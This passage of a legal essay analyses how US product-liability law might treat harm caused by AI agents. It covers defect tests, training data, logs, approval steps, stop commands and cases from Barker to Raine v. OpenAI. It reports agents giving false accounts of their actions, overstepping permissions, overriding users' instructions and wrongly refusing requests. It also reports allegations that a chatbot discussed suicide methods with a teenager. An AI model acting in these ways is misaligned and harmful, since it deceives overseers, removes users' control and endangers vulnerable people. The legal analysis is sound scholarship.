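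Every harm the measure was supposed to prevent is therefore a departure from the developer's intention. The 1998 Restatement defines manufacturing defects, and malfunctions generally, as such departures, so the developer is strictly liable even if it designed the system carefully and the failure was unavoidable. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises developers for adding measures that reduce harm.

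His remedy is to return to section 402A, the 1965 rule. He reads it as a kind of warranty that tort law imposes on sellers, covering malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations. Unlike a contractual warranty, it does not require the injured person to have dealt with the seller or to give prompt notice, and the seller cannot disclaim it. A court would ask whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers adequately warned of the inherent dangers do not expect all risk to be eliminated, so an accident would no longer prove a malfunction by itself.

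If the average injury from the workshop machine costs $50,000 and one stop command in 100,000 fails, the expected tax is 50 cents per command. A rival that sells the same machine without a stop command will probably injure more people, but it owes nothing under section 2(a) because it has no such specification to breach. Geistfeld fears this perverse result. In practice, the rival would face design claims for leaving the command out, and they would probably succeed. The tax therefore distorts a developer's choices mainly where a design claim against such a rival would fail, for instance because the safety measure is so new that leaving it out is still reasonable.

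It is also debatable whether 50 cents is a penalty. *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025) uses the term "enterprise liability" for the theory that manufacturers should spread such losses through their prices. Under that theory, the charge would be the system working properly.

Geistfeld's premise about coding is also open to doubt. Developers set goals for their systems, but they also measure failure rates and decide before release which rates they can accept. One could say that the intended design of the cutting machine is a system that halts 99,999 times in 100,000. The judge in *Benavides* did not require perfect performance, since she found no evidence of any departure from the intended design even though the car had failed to avoid a crash.

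Scholars disagree about what the drafters of section 402A had in mind. Geistfeld builds on Green's *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Restatements* (2009), which argued that the drafters were thinking about how a product performed, whatever the source of the fault. A gun that goes off in its owner's hand when nobody has touched the trigger is defective, and nobody needs to trace the cause. Pushaw defends the legal scholar George Priest's opposing view that the drafters were chiefly concerned with products that fell short of the maker's own standards. Of the 54 examples in the official comments to section 402A, 51 involve manufacturing defects, mostly in food and in products for intimate bodily use. Green answers that most of the earlier cases happened to be of that kind. Pushaw concedes that nobody can now settle what the drafters intended, and that they seem to have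 given little thought to types of defect.

Geistfeld's remedy does not depend on this history, because many states apply an expectations test today regardless of what the drafters intended. His earlier article *Strict Products Liability 2.0* maintains that a clear majority of courts have rejected the view that strict liability for designs is really a form of negligence. Warnings pose a greater problem for the remedy. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that it is hard to say what an ordinary consumer expects from an AI agent known to be imperfect, and that developers can shape those expectations by what they tell people. A seller cannot disclaim Geistfeld's warranty, but a well-drafted warning might achieve much the same result by lowering what consumers expect.

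The remedy also suits some safety measures better than others. Most people would accept that a content filter will sometimes miss a subtle threat. A machine that keeps cutting after the user has said "stop" is more like Green's gun, and a printed warning that this may happen once in 100,000 times would probably not change what people expect when they say "stop". In that case the developer might well be liable under either Restatement.

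### Herbosch and the training data

Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, wants to expand strict liability, whereas Geistfeld wants to prevent it from spreading. Herbosch argues on economic grounds that developers should generally pay for harm their agents cause, with exceptions such as harm that results from a deployer's informed and voluntary choice. Product law falls short of this because courts typically treat an agent's wrong outputs as a design matter and ask whether the design was reasonable. One of his solutions is to classify inadequate training, including poor training data, as a manufacturing defect.

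The classification depends on what counts as part of the product. On a broad view, the product includes the training process, so the choice of data is part of the design. On a narrow view, the product is only the finished weights and the operations that turn an input into an output. Training then resembles manufacture, and bad data resemble a defective component or raw material, such as bad steel in a car. Herbosch thinks the better view may depend on the circumstances, such as whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training.

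The comparison with steel helps answer the objection that every copy of an AI model is identical. A bad batch of steel can weaken a thousand cars in the same way, and each still departs from the manufacturer's plan. With an AI model, flawed training data affects the entire line instead of one batch. However, the judge in *Benavides* left little room for this argument, and Herbosch acknowledges that no established case law supports treating training data this way.

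The narrow view has its own gap, because if the finished weights are the design, a model trained on bad data still matches its design exactly. To find a departure, a court needs a standard outside the weights, and sometimes the developer will have written one. If the cutting machine's developer ordered recordings of people saying "stop", and a contractor labelled 2% of them as background noise, the data did not meet the developer's specification, and a manufacturing defect seems a fair description. If the developer instead knowingly bought a small, cheap set of recordings with few regional accents, it received what it ordered. Calling those recordings inadequate means that the developer should have ordered better ones, which is a complaint about design.

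The proposal works well for contaminated data but poorly for insufficient data. As Herbosch recognises, the claimant would also have difficulty proving causation. Even a well-trained agent makes mistakes, so the injured user would have to show that the mislabelled recordings probably caused this failure to halt. If mislabelling raised the failure rate from one in 100,000 to ten in 100,000, it would account for nine failures in ten, and the claimant might succeed on statistical evidence alone. The claimant would not succeed on that basis if the rate rose only from ten to eleven in 100,000.

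Under this proposal, a developer with sound data and sound training would not be automatically liable for the remaining failures. This avoids most of Geistfeld's perfection tax, but it also gives no compensation to a user whose machine failed without any identifiable flaw in the training.

### Inferring a defect from the event

That user may have another route, the malfunction doctrine. Courts have long allowed claimants to use the accident itself as evidence of a defect, because accidents often destroy other evidence, as when a bottle explodes. Section 3 of the 1998 Restatement permits a court to infer that a defect present at the time of sale caused the harm, without proof of any specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a product defect and did not result solely from other causes. The claimant need not decide whether the fault was in the design or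 the manufacture, which helps when nobody can tell which kind of defect caused an AI failure.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), which defends using existing law for new technology, shows how similar reasoning has worked with software. After many drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated without warning, a federal court in California let the litigation proceed in 2013 even though the claimants' expert was "unable to identify with certainty a precise software bug". Dickinson discusses the case under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an older rule that lets courts infer carelessness from an accident. Section 3 lets them infer a defect in the same way.

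A New York judge was less accommodating in a case reported by Insurance Journal (2026), in which a woman claimed that a malfunctioning touchscreen had made her lose control of her Tesla. Judge Nelson Roman dismissed the suit because she had no expert witness, holding that claims about complex software and vehicle-control systems need competent expert testimony to establish a defect. The Toyota claimants did have an expert, although that expert could not name the bug. Someone whose AI agent has damaged a few hundred dollars' worth of property will rarely be able to afford an expert.

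The first condition is also harder to apply to AI systems. When a car's brakes fail, a defect is the likely explanation, because sound brakes almost never fail. But even a non-defective AI agent will sometimes make mistakes, and Herbosch insists that a wrong output doesn't show that the agent is defective. The inference of a defect should therefore be strongest for simple functions that ordinary machines perform reliably, such as halting on command, and weak for open-ended judgments, such as deciding which of a user's emails are worth keeping.

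### Interaction logs

An interaction log records what the user told the system and what the system then did. It is mostly relevant to the second condition, because it can rule other causes in or out. If the log of the workshop accident shows that the system received a clear "stop" in good time but kept cutting for eleven more seconds, that is strong evidence that the user's own mistake was not the cause. The log may even make the inference unnecessary, because a court that accepts the specification as the intended design can compare the log with it directly.

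Logs can also help the developer by showing that the user spoke too late or had earlier told the system to ignore interruptions, or that the deployer had changed the system's settings. CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Denies Tesla Motion for Summary Judgement in Wrongful Death Suit* (2025) reports that data recovered from the car in *Benavides* showed that the driver had set the system for 45 miles per hour but had pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62. Evidence like this makes it hard to infer a manufacturing defect from the crash alone. It did not end the case, because a driver's foreseeable misuse can be part of a design defect claim.

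An expert can also use the inputs from a log to rerun the task many times on a copy of the machine. If the copy halts in every rerun, the developer will call the accident a fluke, and the claimant will call it a departure from how the machine normally behaves. Which description the court accepts depends on what it chooses to treat as the intended design.

The developer or deployer usually holds the log. The claimants in *Benavides* alleged that Tesla had prevented the Florida Highway Patrol from obtaining the Autopilot data. Herbosch suggests shifting the burden of proof to developers and deployers, which would give them a reason to keep careful records, and notes that the European Union's AI Act already contains logging requirements. Shapira and colleagues found false reports by agents, so an agent's own account of its actions looks like poor evidence unless the log also contains the commands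 it ran and their results.

### Which departures fit

Errors fit section 2(a) best. An error is by definition a case in which the developer meant the system to follow the instruction, so it departs from the developer's plan as well as the user's wishes. The claimant must still persuade a court to compare the system's outputs with that plan rather than compare copies of the system with each other, and *Benavides* suggests that this will be difficult.

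Whether an overstep departs from the intended design varies by product. If Microsoft's draft code came into force, an agent that worked around a rule to finish a task would be departing from its intended design. An agent built to take the initiative might be doing what its developer planned. In the Davos case, the answer would depend on whether Shortwave meant its agent to accept contracts without asking. Yao would take many oversteps out of product defect law. The ordinary defect rules would apply only where the system is purely a tool, and cases of joint planning would be judged by a test borrowed from the law on independent contractors.

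A protective departure is a manufacturing defect only if the developer did not intend it. Secretly holding back the angry email would be a defect when measured against OpenAI's Model Spec, but a rival product that advertised a cooling-off period for angry emails would be working as intended if it delayed the email.

Rule-based refusals do not fit the manufacturing defect category, because the system is following the developer's plan when it refuses. Some refusals are errors, as when a system misclassifies a question about safe doses of a medicine as a request to poison someone and turns away a user who needs the answer. But when the system has applied the rule correctly, a user harmed by the refusal has to argue that the rule itself was bad, which is a design claim.

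## Design defect: whether a different design should have been used

A claimant who alleges a design defect argues that the developer should have chosen a different design. The claimant does not have to prove that the system departed from the developer's plan, and can accept that it did what the developer intended or that every copy has the same flaw. This category covers bad refusal rules, many oversteps, and most errors, since few errors are likely to qualify as manufacturing defects.

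### The two tests in Barker v. Lull

The Supreme Court of California set out the two main American tests for a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker was filling in for the usual operator of a high-lift loader, a machine like a very tall forklift, on a sloping building site. When his load of lumber seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump, and a falling piece struck him as he scrambled away. His main expert said that the loader should have had outriggers (mechanical arms that brace a machine against the ground), a roll bar and seat belts. The jury sided with the manufacturer, but the court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had described the law too narrowly.

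Under the consumer expectations test, the jury asks whether the product performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. If it did, and the design caused the injury, the claimant wins.

Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call risk-benefit, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. *Barker* lists the main considerations: how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer alternative was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and the consumer. The jury may use hindsight, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose.

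California also shifts the burden of proof. Once the claimant proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The judges reasoned that the manufacturer has most of the evidence about feasibility and cost. This seems even truer of an AI developer, which holds the training records and test results. Most states leave the burden on the claimant.

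### When users know what to expect

The expectations test looks like the easier route, since the claimant needs no rival design and often no expert. The Supreme Court of California's *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994) limits it. A collision had torn loose the front wheel of Terri Soule's Camaro, and she claimed that the wheel then smashed the floor into her feet and broke her ankles. The court held that the trial judge should not have offered the jury the expectations test, because ordinary drivers have no idea how a wheel bracket should behave in such a crash. (She kept her $1.65 million, since the mistake had probably not affected the verdict.)

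The test applies only where users' everyday experience is enough to show that a design fell below minimum assumptions about safety, as when a car explodes while idling at a stoplight. In such a case, the manufacturer may not defend its design with expert evidence of risks and benefits. The judge first decides whether the test can apply to the product, according to the notes in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a standard jury instruction.

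A claimant who relies on the wrong test can lose the whole case, as happened in the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026). Four days after buying a Tesla Model X, Mallory Harcourt left the key fob inside it with a door open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, pressed the brake, shifted into drive and drove into her, breaking her leg and pelvis. The car had no start button. It had a PIN feature that would probably have stopped him, but the owner had to set it up, and Harcourt did not know it existed. She relied only on the consumer expectations test and gave up the risk-benefit test. The trial judge said she "may be right" that the car was defective but ended the case before the jury could decide, and the appeals court upheld that decision. It doubted that ordinary consumers share any assumptions about how a car should guard against a toddler doing this. An unexpected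 injury is not enough to prove a defect, since on that basis every product would be defective.

Most of what an AI agent does is closer to Harcourt's car than to the exploding one, because few users could say how safely an agent should sort 4,000 files. A stop command is different. People have used off switches all their lives, so a court might well let jurors decide without experts that a machine should halt when told to. The test may also cover bizarre failures of complicated machines. *Soule* discusses a 1985 case about a loading-dock plate that flew apart, in which the judges imagined a juror thinking: "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." Jurors might think the same about an agent that wipes a disk when asked to rename one folder.

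The claimant will need the second test for ordinary misjudgments. According to Mondaq, claimants in the chatbot cases plead both tests, and after *Harcourt* that looks like the only prudent course.

### The demand for a reasonable alternative

Section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement requires the claimant to point to a reasonable alternative design, which is more specific than a weighing of risks and benefits. Under New Jersey's model jury charge, even if the technology of the day allowed the alternative, jurors must still decide whether it was reasonable in the circumstances and whether its absence left the product not reasonably safe. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that consumer expectations become one factor among several.

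The two lead drafters, Twerski and Henderson (2009), write in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* that they put Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence into plain words. Under the formula, a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Strictly, P should be the reduction in probability from taking the precaution, since few precautions remove a risk altogether. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing culpability in AI systems, applies the formula to agents, with B as the burden of measures such as content filters, human oversight or a ban on launching certain sub-agents.

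A court compares the product with other versions of the same kind of product. In a case about a loader, it asks whether a safer loader was available, not whether loaders should be sold at all. The parties can therefore dispute what counts as the same kind. The manufacturer's expert in *Barker* testified that outriggers would simply have given the loader the capability of a crane. A developer will presumably argue that an AI system that asks before every step is no longer an agent. Whether that argument succeeds should depend on how much less useful the questions would make the system.

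Scholars dispute how many states require proof of an alternative design. Twerski and Henderson, defending a rule they drafted, find that in the overwhelming majority of states a design claim reaches a jury only if the claimant offers plausible proof of one. Sharkey reports that the requirement has not been widely adopted. The two accounts may differ partly because they count different things, since Twerski and Henderson concede that judges vary in what they tell juries. Pennsylvania courts let a claimant use either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test. Nevada's test, which CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)* contrasts with section 2(b), is whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Even in a state that does not require an alternative design, a claimant using the risk-utility test has a weak case without one.

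### Alternatives a claimant can point to

The most promising alternative designs change the software around the AI model, not the model itself. The first is to ask the user before any irreversible step. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research system in which the developer labels each type of action in advance as always irreversible (uploading a file), possibly irreversible (clicking a button) or never irreversible (scrolling a page). The system asks the user before any action labeled always irreversible and goes ahead with those labeled never irreversible. For the rest, a second language model decides whether approval is needed. A working system of this kind is good evidence that the alternative is feasible.

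Asking takes up the user's time and attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched approvals off because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A claimant should therefore describe a design in which questions are rare and informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests telling users whether they could recover from an action and reserving stronger warnings for actions they could not recover from.

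Deciding which actions an agent should ask the user about first is difficult. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by reversibility and by the damage a mistake would do, but warns that this approach depends on sorting them accurately. In May, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reported that only screening adapted to the risk of each action claimed to combine high security with few interruptions, and that no product had yet adopted it. By October, *Let the Agent Do It?* described permission systems that increasingly check the user's instructions before allowing an action, which is at least a step toward such screening. A developer who sold an agent in the spring could more plausibly call such screening unproven than one who sold it in the autumn.

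Spending and permission limits are simpler. The user, or the developer by default, might cap purchases at $200 a day or bar the agent from the live database. Such limits will make the agent fail at some legitimate tasks, and users have to set them before they know what a task requires. They also don't prevent many oversteps. As *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the task calls for, and agents are designed to look for another way after a user denies a request.

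A stop command that always works has the best precedent. In *Bates v. John Deere*, a 1983 case that *Soule* discusses, a man caught his leg in a cotton picker while clearing debris from it. He complained that no emergency shutoff switch was within reach, and the trial court found the design defective under the risk-benefit test. For an AI system, the stop command should run outside the model, so that it does not depend on how the model interprets the word "stop". The main drawback for the user is half-finished work, which can be serious if the system stops while moving a company's records.

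An undo function keeps deleted files for 30 days or holds outgoing email for a minute. This takes up storage and causes delay, and it can't reverse physical damage such as a flooded kitchen. Under staged autonomy, the agent starts with narrow powers that widen over time, so the user gets less help in the first weeks. It is hard to know when to widen those powers. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A system that expands its powers after fifty approvals may therefore be relying on approvals the user gave without much thought.

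Sometimes the developer has already built the alternative design. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, imagine a trial over an app whose safety features were off by default because internal tests had shown that people used the app less when the features were visible. The claimants would show jurors those tests and a comparison of what the company shipped with what it could have shipped. Harcourt could have argued that Tesla should have made the PIN compulsory, but she had given up the legal test under which that argument would matter.

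The alternative design may also be one that obeys users less. Mondaq reports that claimants in the chatbot cases name hard refusals of self-harm requests as a safer design. They object that the system went along with the user.

### A worked example: the home-control system

Suppose a company's home-control system runs the heating, water and locks in many houses and receives 1,000,000 commands a year. (All numbers here are invented.) Some commands are mistakes. For example, a user leaving for a week in January tells the system to turn everything off, the heating stops, and the pipes freeze and burst. Each mishap costs $8,000, all of it damage to the house, so the economic loss rule does not bar a tort claim.

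The company could build the system in three ways. A strictly obedient system carries out every command. A system with free override ignores commands it judges mistaken. It prevents most of the burst pipes, but it also ignores some sound commands, such as an order to shut off the water because of a leak its sensors missed. A system that asks first points out the danger and then does what the user confirms. Its questions cost users an average of $0.10 per command in time and annoyance, and a few mishaps happen while it waits for an answer.

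| Design | Mishaps from mistaken orders | Mishaps from wrongful overrides or delays | Cost of mishaps | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict obedience | 100 | 0 | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Free override | 10 | 50 | $480,000 | $0 | $480,000 |
| Asking first | 20 | 5 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

Compared with strict obedience, asking first costs $100,000 and prevents 75 mishaps worth $600,000. Compared with free override, the same $100,000 prevents 35 mishaps worth $280,000. Both comparisons satisfy Hand's formula, so once asking first is feasible, a court could find either of the other designs defective. The company could not defend the obedient system by saying that it did as it was told, or the overriding one by saying that it usually knew better than its users. (Whether a benefit to the user can excuse a particular override is a separate question.)

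If asking costs more than $0.28 per command, free override becomes the cheapest design. The company could cut the cost by asking only about risky commands. If 2% of commands are risky and the system identifies them correctly, the questions cost $2,000 a year instead of $100,000. But if users tire of the questions and confirm so many bad orders that 60 of those mishaps remain instead of 20, the total cost of asking first rises to $620,000, and free override is cheaper.

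The totals do not settle an individual claim. Asking first would have prevented 80 of the 100 mishaps that occurred under strict obedience, so a user with burst pipes can argue that it would probably have prevented the damage. The ten users whose mistaken orders the overriding system failed to catch have a weaker case, because asking first leaves 20 mishaps of that kind and so was not a safer design for them.

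### Proving what a retrained model would have done

An approval step is easy to explain in court. The log shows where the system would have asked, and the main doubt is whether the user would have said no. It is much harder for a claimant to argue that the developer should have trained the model differently. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes training as an automated trial-and-error search in which weights are "discovered rather than designed". No expert can identify which weight should have been different, and training a new model to see what it would have done could cost far more than the claim is worth.

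Ramakrishnan adds that the real complaint is often that the developer tested too little before release. He thinks that in such a case a question about "an alternative design" would confuse jurors, and that ordinary negligence raises the issue more directly. Sharkey replies that choices about training data and testing can also support a product claim. Both may be right, since a claimant can usually plead both theories. But showing that the developer should have tested for another month doesn't establish what the tests would have found or what the developer would have changed.

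California's shift in the burden of proof does not remove this difficulty, because the claimant must still prove causation. Under *Soule*, a defect is not a legal cause of an injury that would have happened anyway. Ramakrishnan is fairly optimistic about proving causation, at least in negligence claims, because courts often relax the proof required when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole class of plausible claims. In warning cases, for instance, many courts presume that the claimant would have heeded a proper warning. A court could similarly presume that a user would have answered a clear question sensibly, but it is less clear what a court could presume about an alternative model that nobody has trained.

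Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice. Under that rule, a patient recovers a share of the harm equal to the probability that the doctor's mistake caused it. If better training would have prevented 30% of failures like the claimant's, a claimant with $8,000 of damage would receive $2,400. The claimant would receive nothing under the usual rule, which requires proof that the defect was more likely than not the cause. Dickinson considers a more drastic answer, holding the developer liable regardless of fault. Claimants would then not have to find a better design, but having chosen a good design would no longer help the developer's case.

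### Fixes that create new failures

A design that is safer in one accident may be more dangerous in others. *Barker* gives the example of a car whose fuel tank exploded in a crash. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but created a greater risk in other, more common situations. Witnesses for the loader's manufacturer similarly said that seat belts would have kept the operator from getting out quickly. In *Bates*, defence experts suggested that an emergency switch might give workers a false sense of security. That argument failed, so a possible side effect of the alternative is not always enough to defend the original design.

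An engineer could usually list the side effects of changing an older machine, but retraining an AI model can alter its behaviour on tasks unrelated to the fault. A model that has become more cautious about deleting files might also refuse to delete temporary ones, which could fill another user's disk and crash a server. A fair comparison therefore has to cover the whole range of commands, as the table does by including the five new mishaps. Only the developer is likely to have such figures, and if it rejected a fix without measuring the effects, it will struggle to show that the fix would have made things worse.

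### Which comparison to use

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports Buiten's argument, in *Product Liability for Defective AI*, that developers and users should share liability because neither completely controls an autonomous system. Much of how they share it depends on how courts define a defect. If a defect is easy to establish, developers pay for nearly every accident and users have less reason to be careful, whereas if it is hard to prove, users and bystanders bear most of the losses. A user who hands a task to an agent gives up control of the details, but the developer does not gain all of that control because it cannot foresee every situation in which the agent will act. What each party could have prevented depends a good deal on what the court compares the system with.

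Under section 2(b), comparing an AI agent with a human should matter less than most people suppose, because a human is not an alternative design for software. An agent may make fewer mistakes than a secretary and still make some that no secretary would, such as emptying an inbox in order to tidy it. Evidence that the agent outperforms people helps to show that it is useful, but does not rebut a claimant's evidence of an equally useful agent with an undo function.

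An older version of the same model is a convenient comparison because the developer has already built it and an expert can run it on the inputs recorded in the log. If the old version would have asked before deleting the files and the new one did not, the claimant avoids most of the difficulty of relying on a hypothetical retrained model. The developer can reply that the old version was worse at many other tasks. That reply is strong if the claimant argues that the developer should have kept the whole old model, but weak if the new model could have kept the old approval step.

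Rival products can also show what was feasible. Soule's experts relied on the Ford Mustang, which had a different bracket. General Motors answered that the Mustang's design was not distinctly safer in every collision and that a later Ford had copied the Camaro's design. Comparing an AI agent with a rival invites the same kind of dispute, especially if the rival does a narrower job. *Governing AI Agents* considers holding agents built for a specific field, such as medicine, to a higher standard than general-purpose agents in the same field. A higher standard might lead the best-resourced companies to avoid specialised agents and leave them to firms that build less safe ones.

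Courts must also choose the date as of which to judge a design. Most hold sellers responsible only for what was knowable at the time of sale, according to Twerski and Henderson, though a small minority allow hindsight. Unlike a loader, which leaves the factory once, an AI model can be replaced after the customer subscribes. A subscriber who signed up in January may be harmed in June by a model that the developer installed in May, by which time approval steps had become much better. The May date seems fairer, since the developer chose that design then.

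### Expectations that shift as agents improve

Consumers' expectations of a product change even when the product stays the same. In the mid-1970s, few drivers would have known what to expect from an airbag. The California Court of Appeal cites a 1995 case in which judges called the airbag "by now" a commonplace product and let a jury apply the consumer expectations test to one that had inflated in a minor collision.

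AI agents may make the same transition in much less time. While agents are new, users' expectations are either unsettled or inaccurate. Some users expect too little, which would make the consumer expectations test lenient. Others rely on a product name such as "Autopilot" and expect more than any developer can deliver. Under *Barker*, a product that meets consumer expectations can still fail the risk-benefit test, so low expectations do little to protect a developer if a better design was available. Excessive expectations are harder to deal with, because a court has to decide which expectations were reasonable.

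For now, a claimant whose agent lacked an approval step before permanent deletion would probably need an expert to show that the step was feasible and worth adding. If nearly every agent comes to ask before permanent deletion, users will rely on being asked, and a claimant might win under the expectations test without proposing an alternative design.

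## Departures meant to serve the user's own interest

Developers will often have a sympathetic explanation for why their system overrode a user. For example, an assistant may have held back an angry email because the user would have regretted sending it, or the heating may have stayed on because the pipes would have frozen. The figures for the home-control system included the mishaps that overriding prevents, so developers received some credit for this benefit. But those figures do not show whether a good purpose excuses a particular override that harmed the user. No American court appears to have decided that question for an AI system, but courts have dealt with older machines that overrode their operators and with people who helped someone without permission.

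### Aircraft, cars and a school bus

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was close to stalling. In October 2018 a faulty sensor set it off on a Lion Air flight. The pilots brought the nose back up more than twenty times, but the software kept pushing it down until the plane hit the sea. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Five months later a faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. By then pilots knew how to cut power to the motor that MCAS controlled. The crew did this, but they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. When they restored the power, the software pushed the nose down again and the plane crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

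In 2021 Boeing admitted, in the lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash, that the plane had been unsafe, and it accepted liability for compensation. Juries had only the amounts left to decide, so no jury ruled on which feature made the design defective. The redesign is more informative. Boeing kept the software but made it compare two sensors, act only once per event, and never push harder than a pilot can pull. Regulators accepted an automatic override with those limits. A developer could treat the angry email in much the same way, by holding it for a minute with a visible notice and a "send now" button.

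Automatic emergency braking has led to less tragic disputes. These systems stop a car when their sensors detect an imminent collision, but they sometimes brake hard when nothing is there. Owners of several Nissan models sued over such false stops, mainly claiming that they had overpaid for faulty cars. In 2024, in *In re Nissan North America Litigation*, a federal appeals court set aside a ruling that had let them sue as classes, because the trial judge had not properly examined whether software updates had changed the system so much that the owners no longer shared a common complaint. A driver whose neck is injured when a false stop causes a rear-end collision has an ordinary design claim, and the manufacturer would be unlikely to defeat it by explaining that the system was meant to prevent collisions.

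New York's highest court considered the opposite situation, a buyer who declined a safety device, in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A reversing school bus had hit Concetta Scarangella, a driver for the bus company, in the company's parking yard. The manufacturer offered an alarm that sounded whenever a bus reversed, but the company had declined it because the noise would disturb the neighbours, and told its drivers to use the horn. The court ruled against Scarangella, holding that a product is not defective for lack of an optional safety device if three conditions are met. The buyer must know the product thoroughly and know that the device is available. There must be normal uses in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device. And the buyer must be able to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without the device for the buyer's intended use.

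A software company that turns off approval prompts on a test machine containing nothing valuable would probably meet these conditions, but a consumer who clicks "don't ask again" without knowing what the agent might delete probably would not. So a developer that respects an informed refusal of protection has a fairly good defence, at least in New York, and less need to override the user to avoid liability.

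The bus hit someone other than the person who had declined the alarm. In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York* (2019), where a man died in a rented loader that lacked an optional protective door, the same court refused to make an exception for rented products. It treated the rental business as the buyer whose knowledge counted. Applied to AI, this rule would let a well-informed deployer decline a safeguard on behalf of thousands of users who never heard of it. A court might well hesitate to go that far, since a deployer can rarely know what each user will ask for.

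These precedents give operators more control than a developer confident in its own judgment might like, but they do not establish a right to obedience. In each case someone had been injured or had lost money, and the override or missing device mattered because of that loss.

### Surgeons who meant well

Medical law does treat overriding a patient's decision as a wrong in itself. Anna Mohr had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, her surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. He operated skilfully, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota treated the operation as a success, but in *Mohr v. Williams* (1905) the court held that he could still be liable for battery, the intentional touching of another person without consent. The benefit to Mohr and the surgeon's good faith could reduce her damages but did not excuse him.

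Nine years later Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the principle its best-known wording in *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital*. Mary Schloendorff said that she had agreed to an examination under ether and had told the doctors not to operate, but they removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body". (She lost anyway, because the court held that the hospital was not responsible for its surgeons' decisions.)

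Cardozo made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the surgeon has to act before anyone can obtain consent. The exception doesn't let a surgeon override a patient who has answered, even if the surgeon thinks the patient foolish. An assistant that holds back an email while its user is at the keyboard could ask the user first.

Another limit is that the principle protects only adults of sound mind, while several of the best-known chatbot suits concern teenagers or people experiencing delusions. In those cases, it is much easier to defend the argument that the system acted for the user's own good.

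### The missing equivalent in product law

Battery protects a person's authority over their body, so a claimant can win without having suffered any other harm. A court may award a token sum, often one dollar, to mark the wrong. Product liability, by contrast, compensates injury and property damage, and a product that has only departed from its user's instructions has caused neither.

Other parts of tort law do little to fill the gap. Battery requires physical contact with a person, which delaying an email does not involve. Trespass to chattels, the nearest tort for interference with belongings, generally requires actual damage or a substantial loss of use. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff despite its demands that he stop. The Supreme Court of California found no trespass because the messages had neither damaged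 Intel's computers nor impaired their working. A user whose email was sent eight hours late would also struggle to show damage or a substantial loss of use.

If the delayed email goes out in the morning and the delay causes no harm, the user usually has no claim. If the email contained a bid and the delay cost the user a $40,000 contract, the loss is purely economic, and the user has to rely on whatever the developer promised. But if a smart lock keeps its owner inside at 2 a.m. because it rates the neighbourhood as dangerous, and the owner breaks an ankle climbing out of a window, the owner can bring a design claim. The court then counts the lock's protective purpose among the benefits it weighs against the risk.

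Product law differs from *Mohr* here because a manufacturer can defend a design by its effects on everyone who uses it, whereas a surgeon has to justify an operation to the individual patient. If the lock prevents forty robberies a year and causes two broken ankles, the design may be defensible even though neither of the injured owners wanted the protection. This seems harsh on those two owners, which is a reason to ask, when comparing alternative designs, whether the lock could have opened after a warning.

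If the claimant establishes a defect, a court can still reduce the award to account for a benefit, but under section 920 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts the benefit must be to the same interest that the defendant harmed. Suppose a home system shuts off the water against instructions, which kills $3,000 worth of plants but saves a floor worth $2,000. A court might well treat the plants and the floor as one interest, the owner's property, and award $1,000. Saving a television, however, would not reduce the lock owner's award for an injured ankle.

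### Raine v. OpenAI

The plaintiffs in the chatbot suits make the opposite complaint, that the system should have refused, changed the subject or called for help. In the best-known case, Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide in April 2025. Their allegations, which no court has tested, are in the *First Amended Complaint* that their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed that October.

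Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. According to his parents, it became his closest confidant within months, discussed methods of suicide with him and offered to draft a note. They allege that when he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, the chatbot urged him not to. If that is right, he had told the system that he wanted someone to step in, and we can say what would have served him without a theory of his deeper interests.

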